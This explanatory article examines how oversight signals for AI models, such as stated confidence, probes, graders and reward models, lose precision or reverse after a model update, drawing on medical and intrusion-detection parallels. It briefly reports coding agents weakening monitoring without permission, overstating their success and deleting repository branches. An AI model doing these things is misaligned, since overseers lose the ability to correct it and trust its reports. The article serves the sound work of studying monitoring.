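# Why an Oversight Signal Validated on One AI Model Can Fail or Reverse on Another

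## Oversight signals and what it means to validate one

An oversight signal is a score that helps people decide which outputs of an AI model to trust, which to block and which to pass to a human reviewer. The monitored model is the one whose errors or bad behaviour the score should reveal. For example, a coding assistant writes a patch, a second program scores how suspicious the patch looks, and any patch above a certain score goes to an engineer instead of straight into the product.

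Widely used AI models go wrong, and they produce too much output for people to read it all. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, wants monitoring to reveal mistakes and any actions or strategies that nobody authorised. But many of the monitoring techniques are new, and AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) says their limits are poorly understood.

Before relying on a signal, a developer normally validates it by running the monitored model on tasks with known answers and measuring how well the score separates bad outputs from good ones. The results apply to the signal and that model together, so they may not hold if the developer updates the model and keeps the signal. An update here means any change to the monitored model, such as a new version, fine-tuning (further training), distillation (training one model to imitate another) or quantization (storing the model's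 weights at lower numerical precision).

### Kinds of signal

The simplest signal is stated confidence. The model is prompted to follow its answer with a number, such as "Confidence: 80". This needs no access to the model's internals, but the numbers tend to be too high, as *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (2025) found, especially in models whose training taught them to sound assured.

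Token-level confidence uses the probabilities a language model assigns to the tokens (words or pieces of words) it generates. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) takes the geometric mean of these probabilities over the whole answer. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the score is the cube root of their product, about 0.71.

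Another signal is how often a model gives the same answer when asked the same question repeatedly. If seven of ten runs end in the same answer, the score is 0.7. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, compared this score with stated confidence on 17 tasks, using three models that write out long reasoning before they answer. The two signals carried partly different information. In mathematics, a plain average of both signals from only two runs separated right from wrong answers better than either signal alone did with eight runs.

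A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, trained on the monitored model's activations, the internal numbers the model computes while producing an output. A basic linear probe multiplies each token's activations by a set of learned weights, adds up the products and averages the result over the text. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks. Probes need very little extra computation, because the model computes the activations anyway. They can target errors as well as misuse. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) uses them to predict whether a model's solution to a maths problem will be correct.

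A grader is a second model that judges the monitored model's outputs. For example, a developer might give it the log of a coding agent's commands and ask whether any of them went beyond the user's instructions. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that this is now common practice. Developers also combine signals. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes internal monitoring that starts with activation probes and then uses a model-based reviewer. Kramár and colleagues used a probe to decide the clear cases and sent only the uncertain ones to a prompted language model. This combination outperformed the language model alone at roughly a fiftieth of its running cost.

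Finally, a reward model is trained to score outputs, and developers use its scores to train another model, the policy. The reward model might give one reply to a request a score of 1.3 and another −0.4, and training then makes the policy more likely to produce replies like the first. This signal therefore helps change the model whose outputs it scores.

Updating the monitored model replaces more of the measuring instrument for some of these signals than for others. The monitored model itself produces the scores for stated confidence, token probabilities and agreement, so updating it replaces the whole instrument. A probe is separate from the monitored model, but all its input comes from inside that model. A grader stays the same when the monitored model changes, but it receives different text with different mistakes.

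### Measuring a signal on ten answers

Suppose a model has answered ten questions, and each answer has a suspicion score, which here is just 1 minus the stated confidence.

| Answer | Suspicion score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | wrong |
| 2 | 0.75 | wrong |
| 3 | 0.65 | right |
| 4 | 0.60 | wrong |
| 5 | 0.56 | wrong |
| 6 | 0.54 | right |
| 7 | 0.40 | right |
| 8 | 0.30 | wrong |
| 9 | 0.20 | right |
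| 10 | 0.10 | right |

The base error rate is the share of outputs that are bad before any filtering, here 50%. The threshold is the score at which the system flags a case. With a threshold of 0.5, it flags answers 1 to 6. That catches four of the five wrong answers, so the detection rate is 80%. It also flags two of the five right ones, so the false-alarm rate is 40%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are bad, here four out of six, or 67%. It's easy to confuse precision with the detection rate, which is the share of bad cases that are flagged.

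The choice of threshold depends on which errors the person setting it most wants to avoid. Kramár and colleagues minimised a weighted mix of false alarms and misses, giving the most weight to false alarms on harmless traffic.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures the ranking without reference to any threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen bad case gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen good one, with ties counting half:

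$$\mathrm{AUROC} = P(S_{bad} > S_{good}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(S_{bad} = S_{good})$$

The table contains 25 pairs of one wrong and one right answer. In 20 of them the wrong answer has the higher score, so the AUROC is 0.80, compared with 0.5 for chance. An AUROC below 0.5 is a reversal, meaning the signal marks good cases as more suspicious than bad ones when read in the direction the developer validated.

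Calibration is a separate property, the agreement between a stated probability of being right and the observed frequency. The six flagged answers have an average suspicion of 0.67, and 67% of them are wrong. The other four average 0.25, and 25% of them are wrong. The scores are well calibrated, as far as ten answers can show. Dividing every score by ten would ruin the calibration but leave the AUROC at 0.80, because the order wouldn't change. Del and colleagues reported AUROC because a model's stated confidence is often on the wrong scale even where its order is informative.

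Selective prediction means keeping only the answers that a signal marks as trustworthy, and coverage is the share kept. Keeping the four unflagged answers gives a coverage of 40% and an accuracy of 75%, up from 50%. Cacioli (2026), in *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals*, ran this procedure on 20 models with 524 questions each. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 92.7% accurate on all the questions and 98.7% accurate on the 30% where its confidence was highest, but on another model the procedure mostly selected wrong answers.

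The detection rate is the true-positive rate, and the false-alarm rate is the false-positive rate, only if "bad" is the positive class, as it is in all the definitions above. Many papers on confidence treat "correct" as the positive class instead. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), the true-positive rate is the share of correct answers that the user accepts, and the false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that the user accepts. Under that convention, a detector that flags 80% of errors and 5% of correct outputs has a true-positive rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 20%. Flipping both the label and the score leaves AUROC unchanged, but flipping only one turns 0.80 into 0.20, which makes a bookkeeping error look like a reversal.

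"Bad" also needs a definition. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) computes two AUROCs for the same signal, one for whether an error is present and one for whether the error makes the final answer wrong. A signal can be very good at detecting errors and still be useless for predicting which ones will make the final answer wrong.

### What a validation estimates

Write S for the score and E for the outcome, with E = 1 for a bad output and E = 0 for a good one. A validation takes one model M and one set of tasks T and estimates the joint distribution of S and E, meaning how often each score occurs together with each outcome. Every quantity above follows from that distribution. Murphy and Winkler (1987), in *A general framework for forecast verification*, put the checking of weather forecasts on the same basis. One of the ways they split the joint distribution is useful here:

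$$P_{M,T}(S, E) = P_{M,T}(E) \times P_{M,T}(S \mid E)$$

This depends on the base error rate, the spread of scores among bad outputs, and the spread of scores among good outputs. Replacing the model can change any of them.

The detection rate depends only on the scores of bad outputs, the false-alarm rate only on the scores of good outputs, and AUROC on both. None of the three depends on how common errors are, though precision and calibration do. AUROC is therefore useful for comparing settings with very different rates. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) uses it this way, with models that declined to answer between 6% and 83% of the time. But AUROC can't show that the error rate has changed, however carefully it is measured.

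How well a signal works depends on the tasks as well as the model. Del and colleagues found that, across the same three models, stated confidence from a single run had an average AUROC of 0.79 on engineering questions and 0.57 on law questions. Kramár and colleagues found that existing probe designs worked poorly on long prompts when trained only on short ones, and they developed new designs that generalized better.

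Medicine has more experience with this problem than AI does. Doctors use prediction models to estimate a patient's risk, and *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) argues that any single validation only shows how a model performs in one place, at one time and on one patient population. One of its examples is EuroSCORE, which predicts the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. Across 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011, observed mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8%, while the average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6%. The AUROC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 throughout, so EuroSCORE still ranked patients about as well as before, even though it increasingly overestimated their risk.

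Ranking can also be fragile when it depends on something incidental. Van Calster and colleagues also describe a system for detecting hip fractures in X-rays that had an AUROC of 0.78. The AUROC fell to 0.52 when researchers compared fracture and non-fracture cases with similar patient characteristics and hospital details, such as the scanner model. Much of the system's apparent skill had come from the circumstances of the scan, and there is little reason to expect those to correlate with fractures in the same way at another hospital.

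*Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* warns against reading "validated" as a seal of approval, because validation means evaluating performance, and a model can be validated and still perform badly. The AI case is arguably harder than the medical one. The formula that computes a patient's risk stays the same when the patients change, but when a developer replaces a language model, the errors change and, for most of the signals above, so does the source of the score.

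### Three ways to fail

An update can break a validated signal in three ways. An alarm can indicate a different chance of error because errors have become rarer or more common. The same threshold can catch a different share of errors and of good outputs. The signal's ranking of outputs can also weaken or reverse. Small changes to the ten answers can produce each failure without the other two.

An alarm means something different when the new model makes errors less often. Suppose the new model gives nine right answers, with the same score, for each right answer in the table, and gives the same five wrong answers. It then makes 5 errors in 50 answers, and the system flags 4 wrong answers and 18 right ones.

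Multiplying the scores of the original ten answers by 0.8 has the same effect as raising the threshold. Only answers 1 to 3 now score above 0.5, so the system catches two errors instead of four. Two of the three alarms are real, the same proportion as before, so a reviewer who looks only at flagged cases would notice nothing odd.

We can spoil the ranking by keeping the ten scores but reassigning the outcomes. The two highest scores now belong to right answers, the next four to wrong ones, the next three to right ones, and the lowest to a wrong one. The system still flags four wrong answers and two right ones.

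| Case | Base error rate | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Precision | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ten answers | 50% | 80% | 40% | 67% | 0.80 |
| Errors become rarer | 10% | 80% | 40% | 18% | 0.80 |
| Scores shrink by a fifth | 50% | 40% | 20% | 67% | 0.80 |
| Order changes | 50% | 80% | 40% | 67% | 0.48 |

In the bottom row, the results at the threshold are unchanged, but a reviewer with time for only the two most suspicious answers would now find two correct ones, instead of the two errors they would have found in the original order. A user who kept only the most trusted answer would keep an incorrect one.

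Real updates will usually mix these failures, but each has a different remedy. If only the error rate has changed, the developer needs to learn the new rate and interpret the alarms accordingly. If the scores have shifted, the developer can set a new threshold, but this won't help if the score no longer ranks outputs correctly. A completely reversed score would still be informative to someone who knew to read it backwards, but discovering the reversal requires outputs from the new model that someone has already marked as right or wrong.

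### Two versions of a coding assistant

In a hypothetical example, a company runs a coding assistant, and version 1 is wrong 20% of the time. The company builds an error detector and validates it on version 1, where it catches 80% of the errors and flags 5% of the correct outputs. Out of 1,000 outputs, 200 are wrong, and the detector flags 160 of those along with 40 of the 800 correct ones. Four out of five flagged outputs are therefore wrong.

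Version 2 is then released, and it is wrong only 2% of the time. The company keeps the detector, the threshold and the two figures in its safety documentation, but the 80% and the 5% were measured on version 1, and nobody has yet checked them on version 2. Even if both figures held, a much smaller share of the alarms would be real, because version 2 makes far fewer errors. The figures may also change, because version 2's remaining errors may differ from the ones the detector caught in version 1, and its correct code may look different too.

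## How the model's error rate changes what an alarm means

Suppose the detector still catches 80% of errors and flags 5% of correct outputs on version 2. Version 2 gets 20 outputs in 1,000 wrong. The detector flags 16 of those, along with 49 of the 980 correct ones, so only about a quarter of its alarms indicate actual errors.

| Per 1,000 outputs | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 200 | 20 |
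| Wrong outputs flagged | 160 | 16 |
| Correct outputs flagged | 40 | 49 |
| All alarms | 200 | 65 |
| Precision | 80% | 25% |
| Wrong outputs missed | 40 | 4 |

False alarms rise slightly, from 40 to 49, because version 2 writes more correct code for the detector to flag by mistake.

### Bayes' rule for alarms

Write π for the base error rate, d for the detection rate and f for the false-alarm rate. A share πd of all outputs is both wrong and flagged, and a share (1 − π)f is correct and flagged. Precision is the first share divided by the sum of the two, which is Bayes' rule applied to alarms:

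$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}$$

The same rule is easier to use with odds:

$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \times \frac{d}{f}$$

Here d/f is 0.80/0.05 = 16, so an alarm multiplies the odds of an error by 16. With version 1, the odds rise from 1:4 to 4:1, a precision of 80%. With version 2, they rise from 1:49 to only 16:49, a precision of about 25%. To get back to 80% precision while still catching 80% of the errors, the company would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 0.4%.

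An error rate of 2% is realistic for behaviour that overseers care about. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined a public dataset of real coding sessions and found severe cases of agents weakening monitoring or review without permission in 1.9% of sessions, and of agents overstating their success in 1.8%. Bayes' rule applies to these measurements too. If the judge wrongly flagged just 1% of innocent sessions, those false alarms would make up about half of either figure.

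### What changes for the review queue

Whoever staffs the review queue needs to know both the precision and the number of missed errors, because each is misleading alone. Reviewers read 1.25 flagged outputs for every error they find with version 1, and about four with version 2. If a review takes ten minutes, the time needed to find one error rises from 12.5 minutes to about 41. A manager who sees only this increase might decide the detector is broken and switch it off, and then 20 errors per thousand outputs would reach the product instead of 4.

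Missed errors, meanwhile, fall from 4% of outputs to 0.4%. All of this improvement comes from the model, because the detector still misses one error in five. Alarms also fall, from 200 per thousand outputs to 65. But if the better model is used three times as much, the reviewers will be about as busy as before and will find 48 errors instead of 160.

Whether a precision of 25% is good enough depends on how much harm a false alarm does. If acting on a real error gains g and acting on a false alarm loses h, acting on alarms helps on balance only when precision is above h/(g + h). *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) calculated this break-even point for language models that reason in steps, where an outside monitor flags a doubtful step and the model reconsiders it. A false alarm can make the model abandon a sound step. In one case, more than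 70% of the alarms could be false and the monitor would still do more good than harm. But false alarms disrupted Meta's Llama-3.1-8B so much that the monitor needed a precision of at least 56%. A monitor that helped that model at 80% precision would therefore harm it at 25%.

Benchmarks tend to hide this problem because errors are much more common in them than in real traffic. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested language models as detectors of fabricated or garbled citations in scientific papers. In its main public test set, 54% of the citations were bad. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 caught 90.6% of these and wrongly flagged 15.4% of the genuine ones, so 87% of the citations it flagged were bad. The paper takes about 2% as a realistic rate of bad citations at a conference. If the model caught bad citations and flagged genuine ones at the same rates there, only 11% of the citations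 it flagged would be bad.

The most precise independent verifier at that rate, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a precision of about 16% and caught fewer than half of the bad citations. When Kim and colleagues varied the base rate between 1% and 5%, the order of the verifiers by precision barely changed, because in the odds formula a new base rate multiplies every verifier's odds by the same factor. So conference organisers can use a benchmark to choose between verifiers, but not to predict how many innocent authors they will accuse.

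### The base-rate fallacy in intrusion detection

Computer security researchers faced this problem decades ago. An intrusion detection system searches a network's activity logs for signs of a break-in. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) examined how accurate such a system would have to be to be useful. The base-rate fallacy is the common mistake of ignoring how rare a condition is when interpreting a test for it.

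Axelsson imagined a small site that logs a million records a day and suffers two attacks, each affecting ten records, so the base rate is 20 in a million. Even a detector that caught every attack would need a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be real. The detection rate matters much less. At the stricter false-alarm rate, catching only 70% of attacks lowers the share of real alarms from two thirds to 58%. Axelsson concluded that false alarms were the limiting factor and that their number should be judged against the number of intrusions expected. Several detectors of the time had false-alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high for this site.

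Low precision can also make reviewers less effective. Axelsson knew of no experiments on how security staff respond to false alarms, but studies of power stations and factories suggested that most operators completely lose faith in a device by the time half its alarms are false.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a controlled study with 1,053 paid testers that compared human and classifier approval of a coding agent's actions. According to the developer site Hyrax, people blocked roughly 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. These testers were approving ordinary commands rather than answering a detector's alarms, so the numbers don't apply directly here. But version 2's reviewers would also be looking for real problems among mostly harmless cases. The 80% detection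 rate describes the detector alone, and the whole system catches fewer errors whenever a tired reviewer approves a real one.

### Correcting for a new error rate

If only the error rate has changed, the developer can correct the signal without retraining anything. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, set out the correction for classifiers that output probabilities. Suppose a signal gives an output a probability p of being wrong, and the signal was calibrated when the error rate was π. At a new error rate π′, the corrected probability is

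$$p' = \frac{\frac{\pi'}{\pi}\,p}{\frac{\pi'}{\pi}\,p + \frac{1-\pi'}{1-\pi}\,(1-p)}$$

A score that meant an 80% chance of error on version 1 means a 25% chance on version 2, and a score that meant 50% now means about 7.5%.

This requires the new error rate, which the developer may not know. One way to estimate it uses only the share of outputs that the detector flags, r. That share combines the real alarms and the false ones, r = π′d + (1 − π′)f, and solving for the error rate gives

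$$\pi' = \frac{r - f}{d - f}$$

The detector flags 6.5% of version 2's outputs, so the estimated error rate is (0.065 − 0.05)/(0.80 − 0.05) = 0.02. This matches the true error rate, and nobody had to check any of version 2's outputs to calculate it.

Saerens and colleagues called this the standard procedure and proposed an alternative. Their method starts from the old error rate, uses it to correct the probability for every new output, and takes the average of those probabilities as the new error rate. It repeats these steps until the rate settles. They tested both methods with a neural network trained on two equally common classes. When one class made up 10% of the new data, their method put its share at 14.7% on average, and the standard procedure put it at 18.1%. Correcting the network's outputs with their estimate still raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, close to the 94.0% they got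 using the true rate. A rough estimate can therefore be good enough to improve decisions, but a company shouldn't publish it as the model's error rate.

*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) extended the standard method to modern machine learning and proved that its estimates converge on the truth as the samples grow. The method works even if the classifier is biased or badly calibrated. With two classes, the classifier only has to flag bad cases at a different rate from good ones. Epidemiologists had used a similar estimator as early as 1966.

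All of these corrections assume that the scores within each class keep the same distribution. In the notation of the previous section, P(E) changes but P(S | E) doesn't. Lipton and colleagues call this label shift, and their example is a pneumonia outbreak. More patients have pneumonia in January than in August, but pneumonia looks the same on an X-ray, so the assumption is reasonable there.

Relying on the formula is much less safe when a developer replaces a model, because the new model produces both the errors and the correct outputs. Suppose the detector flags 6% of version 2's correct code instead of 5%. It then flags about 7.5% of all outputs, and the formula gives an error rate of 3.3% when the true rate is still 2%. The developer would see the share of flagged outputs but could not tell from it that the false-alarm rate had changed.

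The assumption can fail even if the detector treats every kind of output as before. Webb and Ting (2005), in *On the Application of ROC Analysis to Predict Classification Performance*, pointed out that a class may contain subclasses whose frequencies change at different rates. If version 2 eliminates most of the crude errors that the detector catches easily, the overall detection rate falls because the remaining errors are harder to catch. Fawcett and Flach (2005), in *A Response to Webb and Ting's On the Application of ROC Analysis*, replied that the objection applies mainly to one of two types of problem, and that real problems of the other type exist. A developer can't know in advance which type an update belongs to, so it is best to treat the corrected figures as a forecast and check them against labelled outputs from the new model.

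### Why AUROC can stay high while precision collapses

AUROC doesn't depend on the error rate, as long as the same assumption holds. A thousand outputs from version 1 contain 200 × 800 = 160,000 pairs of one wrong and one correct output, and a thousand from version 2 contain 20 × 980 = 19,600, but the signal ranks the same share of pairs correctly in both.

The coding assistant's detector shows this if we treat "flagged" and "not flagged" as the only two scores. The wrong output ranks higher when the detector flags it and not the correct one, which happens with probability d(1 − f). The two outputs tie when the detector flags both or neither, and ties count half. The total simplifies to

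$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \frac{1 + d - f}{2} = \frac{1 + 0.80 - 0.05}{2} = 0.875$$

AUROC always compares one bad output with one good one, as if half of all outputs were bad, so it is the same for both versions. A company that tracked only AUROC would see 0.875 before and after the update, even though precision fell from 80% to 25%.

### The guessing ceiling

On multiple-choice tests, however, a model's accuracy does limit the AUROC that a signal can reach, because some correct answers are lucky guesses, and lucky guesses look the same as unlucky ones. Althoubi (2026) derived this limit in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, a study of how well agreement between repeated answers predicts correctness.

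Let a be the model's accuracy and c the chance of guessing correctly, which is 0.25 with four options. Assume that the model knows the answer to a share K of the questions and guesses at random on the rest. Its accuracy is then a = K + (1 − K)c, and rearranging gives

$$K = \frac{a-c}{1-c}$$

Among the correct answers, a share K/a come from knowledge and a share (1 − K)c/a from luck. The best possible signal ranks every known answer as more trustworthy than every wrong one. But all the wrong answers are failed guesses, so between a lucky guess and a wrong answer the signal can do no better than a coin toss. The highest possible AUROC is therefore

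$$\text{ceiling} = \frac{K}{a} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{(1-K)\,c}{a}$$

Althoubi applied this to Google's Gemma-3-12B on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions with four options each. The model's accuracy was 0.386, so K = (0.386 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.181. Out of 1,000 such questions, it would answer about 181 from knowledge and guess at the other 819, getting about 205 of those right. More than half of its 386 correct answers would be lucky guesses, and the ceiling is 0.735.

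The observed AUROC for agreement was 0.605. That is 21% of the way from chance (0.5) to a perfect score of 1, but 45% of the way from chance to the ceiling. The signal is still mediocre, though a good part of the shortfall comes from the model's low accuracy.

The ceiling also rises with accuracy. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, with its reasoning mode on, answered 69.5% of the same questions correctly, which gives a ceiling of 0.927. A developer who replaced a weak model with a stronger one could therefore see AUROC rise on this test simply because a smaller share of the correct answers were lucky guesses. The result that AUROC is independent of the error rate doesn't apply here, because the correct answers are a mixture of known answers and lucky guesses, and the proportions change with accuracy.

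Althoubi argues that the ceiling is, if anything, too high, because partial knowledge would lower it further. This holds for a model that can rule out some of the options, but a model with a firm misconception does worse than chance on the questions the misconception affects, and a signal that detected those questions could exceed the ceiling. If every wrong answer came from a recognisable misconception, the AUROC could reach 1. None of the 16 combinations of model and test in the study exceeded the ceiling, and the closest was 0.094 below it, so the formula seems to be a reasonable guide in practice. The ceiling doesn't apply to a grader that knows the answers itself, and it hardly matters for a coding assistant, which has almost no chance of writing a correct patch by luck.

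### Rare errors are hard to measure

A falling error rate also makes it harder to determine whether the detection rate has changed. If the company checks 1,000 outputs from version 1, it finds about 200 errors. If the detector caught 160 of them, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate is about 74% to 85%. In 1,000 outputs from version 2, the company finds only about 20 errors. If the detector caught 16 of them, the estimate is again 80%, but the interval is about 58% to 92%, so the detector could have become considerably worse without the company being able to tell. The company would have to check about 10,000 outputs to find 200 errors again.

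The false-alarm rate doesn't have this problem, because version 2 produces plenty of correct outputs. Precision is also fairly easy to estimate, since the company only has to check the 65 alarms. But the detection rate also depends on the errors the detector missed, and in this example the company would have to read 935 unflagged outputs to find all four of them.

Anthropic faced the same imbalance when it evaluated the classifier that decides which of its coding agent's actions can go ahead without asking the user. Anthropic's engineering blog describes mistakes the company wants to stop, such as an agent deleting remote branches of a code repository after misinterpreting an instruction. According to the blog gu-log (2026), the classifier raised false alarms on 0.4% of 10,000 real actions and missed 17% of only 52 real cases in which the agent overstepped. With these sample sizes, the 95%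 interval is about 0.3% to 0.5% for the false-alarm rate and about 9% to 30% for the miss rate.

Anthropic also tested the classifier on 1,000 synthetic attempts to steal data, and it missed 5.7% of them. Developers can make enough synthetic errors to avoid the problem of small samples. But the classifier missed real examples at three times that rate, and the real examples involved a different kind of misbehaviour, so the larger sample doesn't help much in estimating how often the classifier misses the mistakes that agents actually make.

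## Why a stronger model's errors can be harder to detect

The 80% catch rate of the coding assistant's detector is an average over the mistakes version 1 made. If version 2 makes different mistakes, the rate can fall sharply even if the detector is unchanged.

### A detection rate is an average over kinds of error

Suppose there are two kinds of coding error. Careless slips, such as a function that contradicts its own comment, are easy to spot, and the detector catches 90% of them. Coherent mistakes are harder. The assistant misunderstands what the code is for and then writes tidy, consistent code for the wrong purpose, and the detector catches only 40% of these. If a share w of the errors are slips, the overall detection rate is

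$$d = 0.9\,w + 0.4\,(1-w)$$

With version 1, 80% of the errors are slips, so d = 0.72 + 0.08 = 0.80. If only 20% of version 2's errors are slips, d = 0.18 + 0.32 = 0.50.

| Per 1,000 outputs | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Careless slips | 160 | 4 |
| Coherent mistakes | 40 | 16 |
| Errors caught | 160 | 10 |
| Errors missed | 40 | 10 |
| Detection rate | 80% | 50% |

Version 2 makes fewer errors of both kinds, and missed errors fall from 40 per thousand outputs to 10. The detection rate drops only because slips have declined faster than coherent mistakes. The company is still better off with version 2, but it would overestimate the improvement if it relied on the old detection rate, which predicts only 4 missed errors per thousand outputs. For as many errors to be missed as with version 1, version 2 would have to make about 66 coherent mistakes per thousand outputs. That could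 happen if the company started giving it much harder work.

The missed errors also differ in kind. Of the 40 missed with version 1, 16 are slips, many of which would soon crash the program and get noticed. Nearly all the errors missed with version 2 are coherent mistakes, which could stay in the product for much longer.

The change in mix also means the company can no longer accurately estimate the error rate from the share of flagged outputs. The detector now flags 10 wrong outputs and 49 correct ones, or 5.9% of the total. With the old detection rate, the formula gives an error rate of 1.2% instead of the true 2%, so the company would overestimate how much version 2 has improved. AUROC does fall, from 0.875 to 0.725, but calculating it requires labelled outputs from version 2.

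*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) generalizes the argument by giving each error its own probability of getting past the grader. The detection rate is then 1 minus the average of these probabilities over the errors the monitored model actually makes. A developer therefore has to measure this rate on that model's own errors, because synthetic errors or another model's errors would give a different average.

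Running a grader several times helps only if it catches different mistakes on different runs. Suppose a grader catches 40% of coherent mistakes. If each run has an independent 40% chance of catching each mistake, flagging anything that at least one of five runs flags would catch 92% of them, though it would also raise more false alarms. But if the grader catches the same 40% every time, five runs catch no more than one. The detection rate for a single run is 40% in both cases, so it doesn't show whether more runs would help.

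There is direct evidence that detection depends on where an error comes from. In the *HALLMARK* tests of citation checkers, three language models caught 92% to 100% of the fake citations designed to fool them, but only 66% to 73% of those that a language model had generated. Detection also depends on the kind of flaw. When *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) planted omissions, contradictions and fabrications in chains of reasoning, both people and models found the omissions hardest to detect.

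### Spectrum effects in medicine

Doctors call this problem the spectrum effect, meaning that a test performs differently in different groups of patients. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) traces the idea to a 1978 paper by Ransohoff and Feinstein. Tests mostly misclassify people who are close to the borderline between healthy and ill. Where a disease is rarer or milder, more of the patients with it are near that borderline, so the test misses a larger share of them. A pregnancy test would look better in an antenatal clinic than in the wider community, where some women are in the very first weeks of pregnancy.

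In a hypothetical example, two studies evaluate the same test for bacterial infection. The first compares hospital patients who have an infection with patients from an orthopaedic clinic, and finds a detection rate of 97% and a false-alarm rate of 3%. The second tests the general population, where 10% have an infection, and finds rates of 72% and 8%. A family doctor who used the first study's rates would think a positive result meant a 78% chance of infection, but the second study's rates give 50%.

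The effect can be large. For an exercise test for heart disease, the ratio of the detection rate to the false-alarm rate was 17.0 in patients with lower blood pressure and 3.8 in patients with higher blood pressure. This is the same ratio, d/f, that determines how much an alarm raises the odds of an error. *Sensitivity is not an intrinsic property of a diagnostic test*, a study of how well tissue samples reveal a stomach infection, notes that it is widely known that precision depends on how common a disease is, but people often overlook that the detection rate depends on its severity.

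### How graders cope with stronger models

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough test of this with language models. It tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Each model answered questions and graded the answers of all 15. The questions came from 12 benchmarks and included 2,347 maths problems, 1,196 knowledge questions and 901 reasoning problems in ordinary language. The graders wrote out their reasoning and then marked each answer correct or incorrect, without seeing a reference answer.

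Strong models fail mostly on hard problems, while weak models also fail on easy ones, so a simple comparison of their errors would be unfair. Zhou and colleagues therefore sampled 64 answers per problem from every model and measured error detection only on problems that all 15 models had got wrong at least once. They graded one randomly chosen wrong answer per problem from each model, repeated the selection eight times and averaged the results.

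They report a grader's detection rate, which is the share of wrong answers it rejects, and the share of right answers it accepts, which is 1 minus the false-alarm rate. With Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B as the grader, the detection rate was 68% for wrong maths answers from Meta's Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% for those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. The decline appeared in all three subject areas and with nearly every grader. It also appeared with a 235-billion-parameter model, with two other grading prompts and, less sharply, with graders that reason at length before deciding.

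False-alarm rates, mostly below 30%, also fell as the answering models became stronger. So graders accepted more of the stronger models' answers, both right and wrong. Part of the drop in detection could therefore be leniency towards well-written answers, which a stricter threshold might correct. Yes-or-no verdicts aren't enough to separate this leniency from a real loss of ability to tell right from wrong.

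To find out why detection fell, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini check 98,782 wrong answers for surface errors: self-contradictions, basic mistakes of arithmetic or fact, and failures to reach a conclusion. The stronger the model, the less often its wrong answers contained such errors. In one example, Llama-3.1-8B had to find the probability that two randomly chosen primes add up to an even number. It correctly noted that 2 plus an odd prime is odd, but later counted that case as even and answered 100%, so a grader could reject the answer for contradicting itself without being able to solve the problem.

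This fits the idea that the mix of errors changes, but doesn't prove it. The analysis compares averages for each model, so it doesn't show that graders are equally good at catching a given kind of error whichever model makes it. The mix could change, and strong models' errors of a given kind could also be harder to spot.

A filter therefore removes a smaller share of a strong model's errors, which reduces the benefit of upgrading to a stronger model. On 181 maths problems of moderate difficulty, Google's Gemma2-27B was 10.3 percentage points more accurate than Gemma2-9B. After GPT-4o filtered both models' answers, the gap fell to 2.5 points. Using a better grader didn't solve the problem, since GPT-4o's advantage as a grader over the small Qwen2.5-7B shrank when the answers came from strong models. All of these models are old now, though, and newer graders are considerably better.

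### Wrong answer keys and *Hard2Verify*

Wrong answer keys in benchmarks could produce the same pattern. When the key is wrong, a strong model's correct answer counts as an error, and a grader that rightly accepts it appears to have missed an error. Suppose 1% of the keys used to check the coding assistant are wrong. With version 1, about 8 correct outputs per thousand would be counted alongside the 200 real errors, and the measured detection rate would fall from 80% to 77%. With version 2, about 10 would be counted alongside only 20 real errors, and the measured rate would fall to 55% even though the true rate was still 80%.

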